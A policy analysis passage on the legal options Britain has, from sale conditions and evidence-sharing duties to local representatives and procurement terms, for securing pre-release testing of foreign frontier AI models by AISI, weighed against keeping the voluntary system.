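Parliament could prohibit a developer from selling a frontier model in Britain until officials had tested it. The ban would apply to British sales, so Britain would not need to enforce it abroad.

The American AI Security Act, which US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend this by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the NSA missed the deadline. A British law could include the same exception to reassure companies that a slow test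 would not delay a launch indefinitely.

Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, with about 3% of world output compared with about a sixth, so Alder would lose less by launching there late or not at all. If Alder launched late, AISI would see the model before British customers did, but not before attackers elsewhere. If Alder had never planned to sell the model in Britain, the condition would have no effect.

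If the US government forbade Alder to show the model to a foreign government, Alder could obey both countries only by staying out of the British market. An American order aimed at AISI would then also deprive British businesses of the product. Parliament could exempt a developer whose government prohibits the test, or accept results from CAISI instead. The wording of an exemption would matter because in September 2026 the White House reportedly only asked developers to hold models back. If a request were enough to qualify, American officials could lift the British requirement without issuing a legal order.

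Open-weight models are even harder to cover. A Chinese company that posts a model's weights online for anyone to download hasn't sold anything in Britain. Parliament could extend the rule to publishing a model, but it couldn't stop the downloads. It could also regulate British cloud companies that host the model for customers. Those companies could give testers access, but they wouldn't know how the developer had trained the model, and the weights would already be public.

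Japan and Canada would face an extra difficulty, since their trade agreements with the United States restrict demands for source code before sale.

### A duty to share test evidence

A government could instead require the developer to hand over its own test results, safety plans and incident reports. Korea does this for the largest systems, and the EU can demand such material by a deadline. Complying takes the developer relatively little work, since a careful company already has most of the material, and the weights and any unprotected version of the model can stay on its servers.

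Few companies would give up the British market to avoid this duty. Timing matters more. If the duty began at launch, officials would learn about the danger when everyone could already use the model. A law could start it earlier, for example when training passed a set amount of computing, but a company not yet ready to sell in Britain would have little reason to comply unless it already had something to lose there.

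American objections would also be less likely, though still possible. The Commerce Department could require a licence for a detailed report on a model's hacking methods. Findings by the NSA or the nuclear weapons agency could be classified. A summary of which tests the company ran and how the model scored would be easier to send.

This duty suits open-weight models unusually well, because the company's report would supply information missing from the weights, and testers could use the weights to check much of the report. But Britain would have trouble enforcing the duty against a developer in Hangzhou with no British revenue.

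Officials would have to take much more on trust with closed models. According to Society for Computers & Law, developers told the business committee that they would not release an unsafe model, but the evidence showed that they set different thresholds and judge their own compliance. A penalty for false answers would deter lying but wouldn't do much about a weak test that a company reported honestly, which is why the committee also wants access for evaluators.

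### A required local representative

A representative mainly gives officials somewhere to send an order and someone who has to reply. 4chan objected to the way a regulator served its notices, and a company with a British address would find that much harder to do.

Korea's thresholds apply to the company rather than to a particular model. If Birch, the hypothetical developer with no foreign offices, had enough Korean customers, it would need a representative in Seoul even if it kept its newest model out of Korea. Officials could ask the representative why the model was being withheld, but the representative would not have the model, and whether the company had to answer would depend on the rest of the law. If American law prohibited disclosure, the representative could only report the refusal.

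A developer that only publishes weights could avoid the requirement. It might have no revenue in the country, and people who run a downloaded model on their own machines may not count as users of its service.

### Conditions on public money

Ministers can refuse to buy a model unless its developer lets AISI test it. They probably don't need an Act for this, because departments already set security requirements for their suppliers. Procurement law requires conditions to be proportionate and related to the purchase. A department could reasonably ask to test the product it was buying, with and without its safeguards, but it would find it harder to justify demanding to test every future model.

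Unlike Britain's memoranda with developers, a purchase contract is legally binding, and an American court might enforce damages for breaking it. Luke Cavanaugh and Harry Camilleri suggest a larger role for buyers, in which AISI would help set testing requirements for AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water, and the national accreditation body would certify British firms to do the testing. That would create steady demand for tests of products in use, but not of unreleased models.

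A developer that launches late in Britain loses only some government business in the meantime, and a few departments' subscriptions are worth little to the largest companies. If the US government forbade a test, the contract would probably excuse the developer, and the department would have to choose between an untested model and another supplier. The condition is easy to apply to open-weight models, since the department can let AISI test the copy it intends to use. The US Congress is considering a blunter measure, a bill introduced in October that would bar Chinese open-weight models from federal government devices, according to MeriTalk.

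Britain could also attach conditions to the help it gives AI companies. In the July hearing, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Byrne noted that many beneficiaries of the government's "AI growth zones" were American and cited a complaint that they were getting cheap electricity. Narayan answered that the zones had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment with almost no public money, mainly by speeding up planning permission and other permits. Ministers could offer faster permits in return for early access, much as Australia's parliamentary inquiry suggested for companies that want to train models there. But Narayan called the data centres the foundation of British "sovereignty" in AI, so the government might be reluctant to put them at risk.

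### The case for keeping the voluntary system

The best argument for keeping Britain's current arrangement is that it already provides access to models before release, which other countries have been unable to obtain by law. Neither Korea nor the EU is known to have used its statute to test an unreleased model. The comparison is a little unfair, because Korea never gave itself a power to test and the EU's is still new. But nobody has yet shown that a country without its own leading developers can compel a foreign company to hand over an unreleased model.

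A law could also leave Britain worse off if a company defied it. Ministers would then have to ban a product that British firms and public services use, or back down in public and make the next order harder to enforce. A refusal now is embarrassing but leaves room to negotiate. The government restored AISI's access in October by talking to Washington, and a British order to Anthropic might have made those talks harder. A statute may also become outdated, since a threshold based on training computation can miss a model that becomes dangerous through better methods.

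Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that AISI should rely less on early access and make itself more useful, so that developers have more reason to work with it. They want it to research ways of verifying what AI developers and AI agents have done, in addition to its role in the testing industry. As evidence that it has something to offer, they cite the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found, its freely available testing software and the similar bodies that ten other countries have set up.

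In July, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned that Britain could not necessarily count on its allies and risked losing access to technology "at the whim of its partners", as their chair put it in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*. Supporters of the voluntary system can argue that no Act of Parliament would change a decision made in Washington, but that argument does not cover a duty to share test evidence, or access to products already on sale in Britain, where the developer has British revenue at stake and US officials have less reason to object.

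Outsiders could judge the voluntary system better if ministers named the companies that have declined a test, as the science committee's predecessor asked in 2024. Naming them would not require any power over anyone abroad.
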